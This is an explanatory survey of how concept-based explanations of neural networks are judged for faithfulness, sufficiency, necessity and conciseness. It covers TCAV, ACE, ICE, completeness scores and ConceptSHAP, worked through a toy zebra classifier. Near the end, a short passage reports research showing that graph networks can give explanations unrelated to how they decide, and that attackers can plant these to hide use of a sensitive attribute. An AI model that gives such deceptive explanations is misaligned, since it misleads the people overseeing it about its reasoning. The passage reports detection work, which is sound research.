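# Evaluating Concept-Based Explanations: Faithfulness, Sufficiency, Necessity and Conciseness

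## What a concept-based explanation is and which parts of it can be judged

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped", "wheel" or "has a fever". Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, though the same methods also apply to language models. The older way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output. It shows which parts of the picture mattered, but not what the model detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap does little to explain the mistake, but the concept-based explanation offers a reason. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures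 of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow.

An explanation like this can be plausible but false. It may include concepts that the model hardly uses, omit one that the output depends on, or be too long to follow. Researchers therefore judge these explanations on faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects how the model reaches its output), sufficiency (whether the chosen concepts are enough to produce the output), necessity (whether the output depends on them) and conciseness (whether the explanation is short enough to use). Applying any of these criteria requires knowing what an explanation consists of.

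### The model's internal representation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and we can split it in two at any layer. The first part, the encoder h, turns the input x into a list of numbers z = h(x), often hundreds or thousands of them. The second part, the head g, turns z into the output, so the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)). The list z is the model's representation of the input. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. If the split comes just before the last layer of a classifier, the head multiplies each entry of z by a learned weight for each class, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the logit of that class, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit.

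Single entries of z make poor units of explanation because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Most methods instead look for directions in the space of representations. They assume that a network encodes a concept such as "striped" as a direction in this space, an assumption that Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, and many others call the linear representation hypothesis. A vector that points in a concept's direction is its concept vector.

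Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, ran a small check of the hypothesis on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space. They pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank canvas and tried to reproduce the representation of the combined picture as a weighted sum of the two separate ones. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the even split expected if representations combine linearly. But the fit was far from exact. The cosine similarity between the sum and the true representation, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.76 for pairs of images and 0.88 for pairs of captions. Directions are therefore a workable approximation, but they probably miss something.

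Some papers don't tie a concept to a single direction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and leaves open whether the model represents it by one number, a vector or a map over the image. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou et al., 2019) gives no precise definition, but requires that examples of a concept be meaningful on their own, resemble one another, and matter for the prediction.

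### Vocabulary, scores, importances and display

The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts a method can use in its explanations. If the model relies on something outside the list, the explanation cannot include it.

For a given input, each concept in the vocabulary has a concept score, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the representation z. Canizales and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between z and the concept vector, which can be negative. Other methods project z onto the concept vector, or write z as a weighted sum of concept vectors and use the weights as scores.

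Concept importance, which is easily confused with the score, is a separate estimate of how much the concept matters for the output. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass, where "grass" may be essential for describing what the network represents but play little part in the output "St Bernard".

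For example, suppose the representation has only two entries, the concept vector for "dog's head" is (1, 0), the one for "grass" is (0, 1), and the photograph gives z = (2, 3). The scores are then 2 for dog's head and 3 for grass. If the weights for the class "St Bernard" are (4, 0.1), the logit without the constant is 4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.3. Dog's head contributes 8 of this and grass 0.3, although grass has the higher score.

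ICE, a method from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), multiplies score by weight in this way. The explanation leaves out any part of z that the concept vectors do not reproduce. When the head is not linear, there is no fixed weight, and a common substitute is the slope of the output with respect to the score. Importance is then uᵢ × ∂f/∂uᵢ, where uᵢ is the score of concept i.

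The best-known measure of importance, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), works differently. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For each image of a class, one computes the slope of the class's logit as z moves a tiny step along the concept vector v, S(x) = ∇g(z) · v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. In the St Bernard example, the slopes are 4 and 0.1, and they are the same for every image because the head is linear. Both concepts therefore get the maximum score of 1. TCAV rates grass as equal in importance to the dog's head, while the previous definition makes it negligible, even though both calculations are correct. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the size of the slope instead of its sign.

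The reader of an explanation does not see these vectors. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) represents the explanation as a pair, scores and importances, which a visual interface then conveys to the user. The interface might show a name for each concept, the images that score highest on it, or a heatmap of where it occurs. For text, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tried showing the five words that most activate a concept.

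*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a complete example for a scene classifier. The output is "bedroom", and the explanation begins with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee-table and +1.3 for sky, followed by 34 more concepts. The numbers are coefficients of a linear formula fitted to reproduce the classifier's predictions from labels of what each picture contains. Sky unexpectedly counts in favour of "bedroom", and readers can't tell from the explanation whether this is a real quirk of the classifier or a flaw in the explanation itself.

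A concept-based explanation can go wrong in any of its parts. The vocabulary may lack a concept that matters, a concept's score may respond to something other than what its name suggests, an importance value may be wrong, or sound numbers may be given a misleading label. Poché and colleagues complain that existing measures often examine only the space of concepts and neglect how well the explanation communicates them.

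### Where the concepts come from

TCAV learns concepts from labelled examples. The analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their representations apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. In one experiment, as few as 30 pictures per concept were enough. Because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors, but the result still depends on the analyst's choice of pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from two different image collections. On average, the two vectors for a concept had a cosine similarity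 below 0.1, meaning they were almost perpendicular, even though they detected the concept reasonably well.

**Automatic discovery.** ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, needs no labelled concepts. It cuts the images of a class into segments at three scales, passes each segment through the network and clusters the resulting representations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. ICE and CRAFT replace clustering with factorisation. They stack many representations as the rows of a matrix A and approximate it as UVᵀ, where U and V are smaller matrices without negative entries. The columns of V are concept vectors, and U holds the scores. According to Fel and colleagues, the advantage is that factorisation can describe a representation as a mixture of concepts, whereas clustering assigns it to exactly one. People have to name the discovered concepts. When 30 participants described ACE's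 concepts in one word, 56% on average chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. That is fair agreement, but two readers could still easily interpret the same concept differently.

**Text embeddings.** CLIP places captions and images in one space, so a concept vector can be computed from a phrase. Canizales and colleagues write several captions that mention the concept, pass them through CLIP's text encoder and average the results. To explain a different vision model, they learn a linear map between its representations and CLIP's. Bhalla and colleagues use a general vocabulary of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of captions. They write each image's representation as a weighted sum of a few of these concepts' vectors, with no negative weights, and recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image.

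A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a representation from a few active features out of a large learned set. Each feature's direction serves as a concept vector, and its activation serves as the score. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies an SAE to CLIP's image representations and uses a multimodal language model to name each feature from the images that score highest on it. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can produce a very different vocabulary of features that reconstructs the representations about equally well.

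A **concept bottleneck model** first predicts scores for a fixed vocabulary of concepts, often learned from human annotations, and then computes its output from those scores. Kumar and Ahuja separate these models from the methods above because a bottleneck model is meant to replace an opaque model rather than explain one. Bottleneck models still need to be checked, since the scores can carry information beyond what the concept names convey, a problem known as leakage.

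### One input or a whole class

A local explanation concerns the output for one input, while a global explanation concerns a class or the whole model. TCAV and ACE are global, and ICE provides both kinds. The distinction affects what a statement like "jerseys are important for basketball" means. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the basketball class in a well-known classifier was players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. This finding is useful for understanding the class, but it does not establish why the classifier gave a particular picture that label, especially if the picture contains no jersey.

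There are several ways to build global importances from local ones. Poché and colleagues take a concept's largest local importance among the training examples assigned to a class. Fel and colleagues measure how often a concept is the most important one (its prevalence) and how accurate the classifier is on those images (its reliability). For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. "Pile of round, yellow objects" was also a main concept for some images, but the classifier was right on only 40% of those. A single global ranking would hide that difference, so local importances are more useful for investigating a model's mistakes.

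### A small example: the zebra classifier

Real models make it hard to see what the four properties require, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A toy classifier avoids the problem. It outputs "zebra" when stripes are present and at least one of hooves or mane is present:

zebra = stripes AND (hooves OR mane)

The vocabulary has three concepts (stripes, hooves and mane), each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. Of the eight possible combinations of scores, three give "zebra". The image being explained shows all three concepts, so its scores are (1, 1, 1) and the output is "zebra". Removing a concept means changing its 1 to a 0, which is much cleaner than any way of removing a concept from a real network.

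Suppose someone explains this output with the set {stripes, hooves}. The explanation is faithful if it reflects the rule by which the classifier arrived at "zebra". To test sufficiency, we keep stripes and hooves, remove the mane, and check whether the output is still "zebra". To test necessity, we remove stripes and hooves together, keep the mane, and check whether the output changes. Conciseness concerns the size of the set, and in particular whether a single concept could have replaced the two.

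## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people, and criticize many papers for confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will believe the prediction was based on factors that did not influence it.

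### Plausibility, accuracy and readability

It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, some systems explain a model's outputs using a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing ensures that the text reflects the model's computation. Explanations can also be faithful but implausible. "Ski pants" seems an absurd reason to label an astronaut "shovel", but it is a faithful one if the classifier relied on it.

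Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could answer would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

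Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy, because wrong outputs should be explained as faithfully as right ones. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which take a network of nodes and edges, such as a molecule, as input. Some of these models select the part of the graph that is supposed to determine their output and present it as the explanation. One such model classified every test graph in a benchmark correctly, but its explanations scored only 35 out of 100 for faithfulness. On a different test set, another model's faithfulness score rose from 36 to 50 after a change to its design, while its accuracy stayed at 23%.

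Readability, meaning how easily people can grasp what a concept stands for, is also distinct from faithfulness. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, examined concepts from a small language model. One sparse autoencoder feature responded to "north", "west", "east" and "northern", while another responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician". The first is much easier to read, but the model does not necessarily rely on it more. An explanation built on the second feature could be faithful and still be useless to a reader. Across 200 concepts, correlations between measures of readability and measures of faithfulness ranged from 0.0 to 0.3.

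Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the computation it describes, so a critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This seems right, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and researchers have proposed many.

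### Three claims and their tests

Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so testing it requires a definite claim that could be true or false. A list of concepts with numbers beside them does not settle which claim that is. Readers can take it in at least three ways:

- **Recovery claim:** the output can be computed from these concepts.
- **Effect claim:** changing a concept changes the output by this much.
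- **Mechanism claim:** the model internally uses these concepts.

The zebra classifier, which requires stripes and at least one of hooves or mane, shows how much these differ. Suppose each test photograph shows either a zebra, with all three concepts present, or a salmon, with none, and an explanation attributes the output "zebra" to the single concept "hooves".

An explanation can be tested as a recovery claim, meaning a claim that the classifier's outputs can be reproduced from the concepts the explanation names. The test is to build a rule from those concepts, known as a surrogate, and compare its outputs with the classifier's. The rule "zebra if there are hooves" passes because it matches the classifier on every photograph in the set. This result depends on which photographs are included, since a single photograph of a horse would break the rule.

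Testing a claim about a concept's effect requires an intervention. For example, an evaluator removes the hooves from a zebra photograph, keeps everything else, and runs the classifier again. The output is still "zebra" because the mane remains. The effect of hooves is therefore zero in this photograph, and an explanation that gives them a large effect is wrong, however well the surrogate performed.

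To test a claim about mechanism, an evaluator has to examine the classifier's internal computation. For example, two versions of the classifier could implement the same rule differently. One adds the scores for hooves and mane and checks that the sum is at least 1. The other checks for a mane and checks for hooves only if there is none. Both give the same output for all eight combinations of concepts, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. But on a zebra with a mane, only the adding version uses hooves. Removing the hooves lowers its internal sum from 2 to 1 but changes nothing inside the other version.

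Many published tests skip this last step. Jacovi and Goldberg trace them to a working assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption makes mechanism claims testable from outside the model, but the two zebra classifiers violate it. In real networks, researchers usually test mechanism claims by editing internal activations and observing the effect on the output. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, studied circuits, the parts of a language model that supposedly carry out a specific task, and found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to how the experimenter disables the rest of the model.

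An explanation can be true in one sense but mislead readers who take it in another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such cases in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), and call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They consider text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had treated the highlights as faithful by construction, since the predictor has no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the pattern of highlighting, such as by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another.

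Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of highlights could signal a model's decision by training a new classifier on the positions alone, without the words. For one model of film reviews, the classifier predicted the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the signal. But it shows that "the predictor saw only these words" is a weaker claim than "the predictor decided based on what these words mean", which is how most readers would understand a highlight. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a similar problem.

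### When two measures rank explanations oppositely

Even for one kind of claim, measures can conflict. Two of the most common come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of selected words. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input x, and R for the selected words. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

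comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because the selected words alone nearly preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because removing those words weakens it. Both scores measure degree, whereas the formal definitions of sufficient and necessary sets depend only on whether the output changes at all.

The same formulas work for concepts. Suppose a graded version of the zebra classifier gives these probabilities:

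| Concepts kept | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|
| stripes, hooves and mane | 0.95 |
| stripes and hooves | 0.90 |
| stripes and mane | 0.90 |
| hooves and mane | 0.35 |
| hooves alone | 0.30 |
| mane alone | 0.30 |
| stripes alone | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this is the original rule. One explanation of the zebra photograph might name only stripes and another only hooves. For stripes, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. For hooves, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Hooves have the better (lower) sufficiency score, and stripes have the better (higher) comprehensiveness score. Stripes are weak evidence on their own because they might belong to a deckchair, but no other concept can replace them. Hooves are stronger evidence on their own, but the mane can replace them.

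Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They show how easily this happens by comparing three explanations of one output from a model with four features. One explanation ranks first on sufficiency, another on comprehensiveness, and the third on infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the importance scores and the actual change.

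Such reversals also occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues scored several ways of ranking words by importance on seven datasets, averaging over deletions of the top 1% to 50% of words. One ranking used the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to an internal average. Another used the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each word. On five of the seven datasets, the gradient scored better on comprehensiveness and attention scored better on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps were at most 0.015, however, so this is weaker evidence than five reversals in seven datasets would otherwise be. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) also found that widely used measures give conflicting rankings of explanations.

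### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues account for these conflicts by splitting every measure into three choices. It has to fix which comparisons to make, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model. It needs a rule for assessing each response, and a way to aggregate the assessments into one number. In symbols,

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation, which is usually an average. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

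Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ mainly in the comparison: sufficiency keeps only the selected features, while comprehensiveness removes them. Other measures differ in the assessment. "Prediction gap on important features" uses the absolute change in the output, so a feature whose removal raises the probability by 0.2 scores 0.2, whereas under comprehensiveness it would score −0.2. Aggregation matters when there are many comparisons. An average is higher when the changes are large, while a correlation is higher when the importance numbers rise and fall with the observed changes, whatever the size of those changes.

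Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of this disagreement. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or agree on exactly what to measure but measure it with error. They argue that most of the disagreement is about the details. All eight measures check a claim about the model against the model's behaviour, but the general requirement of accuracy does not determine which claim to check.

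Measurement failure probably explains more of the conflict than this suggests. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) began with exactly correct explanations of a simple model of tabular data, then shuffled a growing share of them so that they no longer matched their inputs. Any sound measure should give steadily worse scores as that share grows. Only one of the three they tested did, and prediction gap on important features was among the two that failed. That measure also requires choosing how many top features to perturb. Nobody had a theoretical reason to choose one number over another, and in one experiment the best-scoring explanation changed twice as the number increased.

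### Denied credit and the purpose of an explanation

If the definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open, they need another justification. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they should be justified by the purpose of the explanation, using a legal example. A lender in the United States that denies someone credit must send a notice with the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The notices are supposed to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their application or correct errors in it.

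Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to list in a notice to an applicant when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It groups the model's inputs into factors the applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order. A factor's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the model's score when that factor switches. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

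The choice of reference profile is open, but the notice's purpose gives fairly clear guidance. The notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and applicants want to know where they fell short, so the reference should be an applicant who just qualifies. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration used a much stronger profile, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

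Joint effects are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a rescaled version of the predicted probability of default. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

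The alternative, ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone, fails in the opposite case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, then fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Hooves and mane are related in this way in the zebra classifier. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which measure to use. They argue convincingly that the purpose of a notice rules out some measures that look reasonable in the abstract, but purpose alone may not single out one measure.

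### What carries over to concepts

Shanklin and colleagues analyse feature attributions, which give each input feature an importance, and selected passages of text. They do not cover concepts, but the three choices still apply, because anyone who tests a concept-based explanation must also decide what to compare, how to assess the response and how to combine the results. They must also justify these choices by what the explanation is for.

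Deleting a word from a text is a well-defined operation, but removing a concept usually means editing the model's representation along a concept vector. If the vector is poor, the edit may remove too little or too much, and the test will give a misleading score to an otherwise correct explanation. Concept-based explanations also often come with claims about the model's mechanism. Shanklin and colleagues cover only measures that run a fixed model on altered inputs, and they note that someone who judges explanations by the model's internal computation would hold a rival idea of faithfulness. Disagreements about the faithfulness of concept-based explanations may therefore be more fundamental than those about word-based explanations.

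Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence on concepts. They tested measures that either push a representation a tiny step along a concept or remove the concept completely, then record the change in the output in one of several ways. The measures they kept after checking for reliability had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 with one another. On the scale they used, a correlation of 0.5 without ties means that two measures order three out of four pairs of concepts the same way. Measures that shared a type of edit or a way of recording the change agreed more closely, as the three-part account would predict.

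These measures score a concept by how much it affects the output, so a concept with little effect counts as unfaithful even if the explanation correctly gives it an importance near zero. They therefore measure the concept's importance more than the explanation's accuracy.

### Is faithfulness a poor goal?

Azzolin and colleagues reach the pessimistic conclusion that optimising for faithfulness "is not always a sensible design goal". They also prove that two measures of the same type can differ by as much as their scale allows, but their conclusion rests on a different result. They show that for a class of graph networks that never map two different inputs to the same internal result, a perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's label must contain the entire graph. Such an explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned. This is a good argument against demanding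 perfect faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against. Azzolin and colleagues point out that one can settle for a smaller explanation that is faithful enough.

The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the measures do not all estimate the same quantity. In the zebra example both rankings are correct, since hooves alone preserve more of the prediction and losing the stripes harms it more. The results of DeYoung and colleagues also contain more agreement than the reversals suggest. The reversals were all among the weaker methods, and both measures ranked the same method first on each of the seven datasets. On six datasets that was a third method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered versions of the text, and on the other it was the gradient.

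Researchers can sometimes repair a bad measure. Azzolin and colleagues found that the score from a common test of necessity barely changes when an explanation includes many irrelevant edges. It went from 18 to 21 when they enlarged the explanations from 30% to 90% of the graph's edges. They replaced the test with one that deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, and the score then fell from 54 to 34, as it should. It remains difficult to check a measure against a ground truth, because for most models nobody knows the correct explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models write out, therefore treats all existing measures as proxies and recommends using several together.

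Giving up on faithfulness would also make it harder to catch misleading explanations. In a follow-up paper, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), Azzolin and colleagues show that graph networks can classify as well as possible while presenting explanations unrelated to how they decide. Such explanations can arise naturally, and an attacker can also plant them to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. Neither the model's accuracy nor the plausibility of the explanations would reveal that they are unfaithful. Most existing measures can miss them too, so the researchers designed one that reliably flags them.

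## Whether the model's output can be recovered from the concepts

Of the three kinds of faithfulness claim, the recovery claim (that a reader could compute the model's output from the concepts) is the easiest to test, because the test doesn't require changing the inputs or the model. It needs only a set of inputs, their concept scores and the model's outputs. The idea comes from statistics, where a summary of data is sufficient for a question if the full data would add nothing to the answer. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias from 100 flips needs only the number of heads, not the order of the flips. When concept scores are sufficient for a model's output in this sense, some function of the scores reproduces the output on every input. If no such function exists, the model relies on something the scores leave out.

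### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a number, the completeness score. They split the model into an encoder h and a head g, compute the concept scores u(x) of each input, and search for a function r that turns the scores back into a representation. The head then classifies r(u(x)) as if it were an ordinary representation. The score is

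η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

Here A_model is the model's accuracy, the share of inputs for which its top class is the true label. A_concepts is the accuracy of g(r(u(x))) with the best possible r, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting A_chance is meant to give useless concepts a score of 0. Dividing by (A_model − A_chance) makes the score 1 when the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy.

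In the experiments, r is a small neural network with a hidden layer of 500 units, and training adjusts r but not the head. Keeping the original head makes the score specific to the model being explained and takes far less computation than training a new classifier. Training may not find the best r, so the measured score is a lower bound on the true score.

The zebra classifier, for example, requires stripes and at least one of hooves or mane. Suppose all eight combinations of these concepts are equally common and the true labels agree with the classifier. Someone who knows only whether an animal has stripes should guess "zebra" if it does and "not zebra" if it doesn't. This is right for seven of the eight combinations and wrong only for stripes without hooves or mane. If chance means flipping a coin, stripes score (7/8 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 3/4.

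A coin flip is too weak a baseline here because only three of the eight combinations are zebras. Someone who always guesses "not zebra" is right 5/8 of the time, so an empty list of concepts would score 1/4. With 5/8 as the baseline, the empty list scores 0, stripes score 2/3, and hooves alone score 0. Using a coin flip to correct for chance therefore works as intended only when the classes are about equally common.

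Completeness can also stay at zero until the last concept is added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, with each concept independently present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, because it still depends on the missing concept. TCAV, which measures only slopes, might miss such concepts. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer called the example pathological because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. Another pointed out that the score depends on the design of r and on the layer at which the analyst splits the model.

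A more serious problem is that the score compares the surrogate with the true labels instead of the model's outputs. Suppose the model and the surrogate are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs. They disagree on 20% of inputs, yet the completeness score is a perfect 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with the model's outputs because, in a loan decision for example, whether an applicant eventually repaid is irrelevant to how their profession influenced the model.

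With that change, and with a single yes-or-no concept c and a model whose output is +1 or −1, they prove that the best achievable agreement is

½ + ½ Σ |average output when c = ℓ| × P(c = ℓ)

where the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. For stripes, the average output is ½ when they are present and −1 when they are absent, so the formula gives ½ + ½ (½ × ½ + 1 × ½) = 7/8, as before. Nobody has to train r in this case. The formula also makes it clear that the score measures an association in the data, which is why hooves alone get full marks on photographs of only zebras and salmon.

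### A test with known concepts

Yeh and colleagues tested whether maximising completeness leads to the right concepts by building a dataset in which those concepts were known. Each image contains up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and each kind is present half the time. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depend on only five of the shapes. One label, for example, is true when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. Their method then learned five concept vectors by maximising completeness, with an extra term that favours vectors that are close to their nearest image patches and far from one another.

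Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches nearest to each vector and chose the shape the patches had in common. With this method they identified all five relevant shapes. They identified an average of 3.0 with a version of ACE, 3.8 with clustering, and 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which representations vary most. The other methods found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked out an irrelevant shape. This is good evidence that completeness is a useful target when the true concepts are simple and separate, though real concepts rarely are. The study was also small, with only eight students seeing each method.

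A high score is less informative in the experiment on film reviews. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Two covered negative phrases, such as those containing "worst" or "awful", and two covered mostly positive ones. But a single concept called "positive review" could score 1 by duplicating the classifier's output, because completeness measures how well the output can be recovered from the concepts, not whether they help anyone understand how the model arrived at it.

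### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

Completeness belongs to a set of concepts, and a reader will usually want to know how much each one contributes. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides the score by Shapley values, as the credit-denial procedure did with an applicant's score. Each concept receives its average increase in completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could join the explanation. For m concepts, the importance of concept i is

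sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where S runs over all sets that leave out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before i in a random order.

To apply this to a single zebra photograph, we can replace completeness with a simpler value, 1 if a set of concepts preserves the output "zebra" and 0 if it doesn't. The sets worth 1 are {stripes, hooves}, {stripes, mane} and all three concepts together. In each order, one concept turns the value from 0 to 1:

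| Order of joining | Concept that completes "zebra" |
|---|---|
| stripes, hooves, mane | hooves |
| stripes, mane, hooves | mane |
| hooves, stripes, mane | stripes |
| hooves, mane, stripes | stripes |
| mane, stripes, hooves | stripes |
| mane, hooves, stripes | stripes |

Stripes complete the set in four of the six orders, while hooves and mane each complete it in one. So the importances are 2/3 for stripes and 1/6 each for hooves and mane.

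ConceptSHAP itself uses completeness over a whole dataset, so it divides the credit differently. If all eight combinations are equally common and the baseline is 5/8, stripes alone have a completeness of 2/3. Adding only one of hooves or mane doesn't change this, but adding both raises it to 1. ConceptSHAP therefore assigns 7/9 to stripes and 1/9 each to hooves and mane.

The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The importances add up to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal importance, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and if two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, their importances combine in the same way. The last condition lets Yeh and colleagues split a concept's importance by class. The number of subsets doubles with each added concept, so they estimate the values by regression instead of computing every subset.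 For the film reviews, the four estimates are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90, slightly less than the total completeness of 0.97. The first condition holds only when an empty set scores 0 and the values are exact, so one of these requirements probably wasn't met.

The same experiment shows that a concept can matter more than another for recovering the model's output but influence that output less. Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of each concept to the test reviews, whose average score was 0.516. Phrases from the first negative concept lowered the average to 0.103, while phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value. They guess that it helps identify mildly negative reviews, which the first concept misses.

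### Rebuilding the representation

Zhang and colleagues test recovery without training anything extra, because ICE's factorisation can already turn concept scores back into a representation. They pass the rebuilt representation through the original head and compare the result with the model's real output. They measure the share of images that keep the same top class, and the gap between the real and rebuilt logits of the correct class, relative to the size of the real logit. Both measures compare the surrogate with the model, which avoids the problem with true labels.

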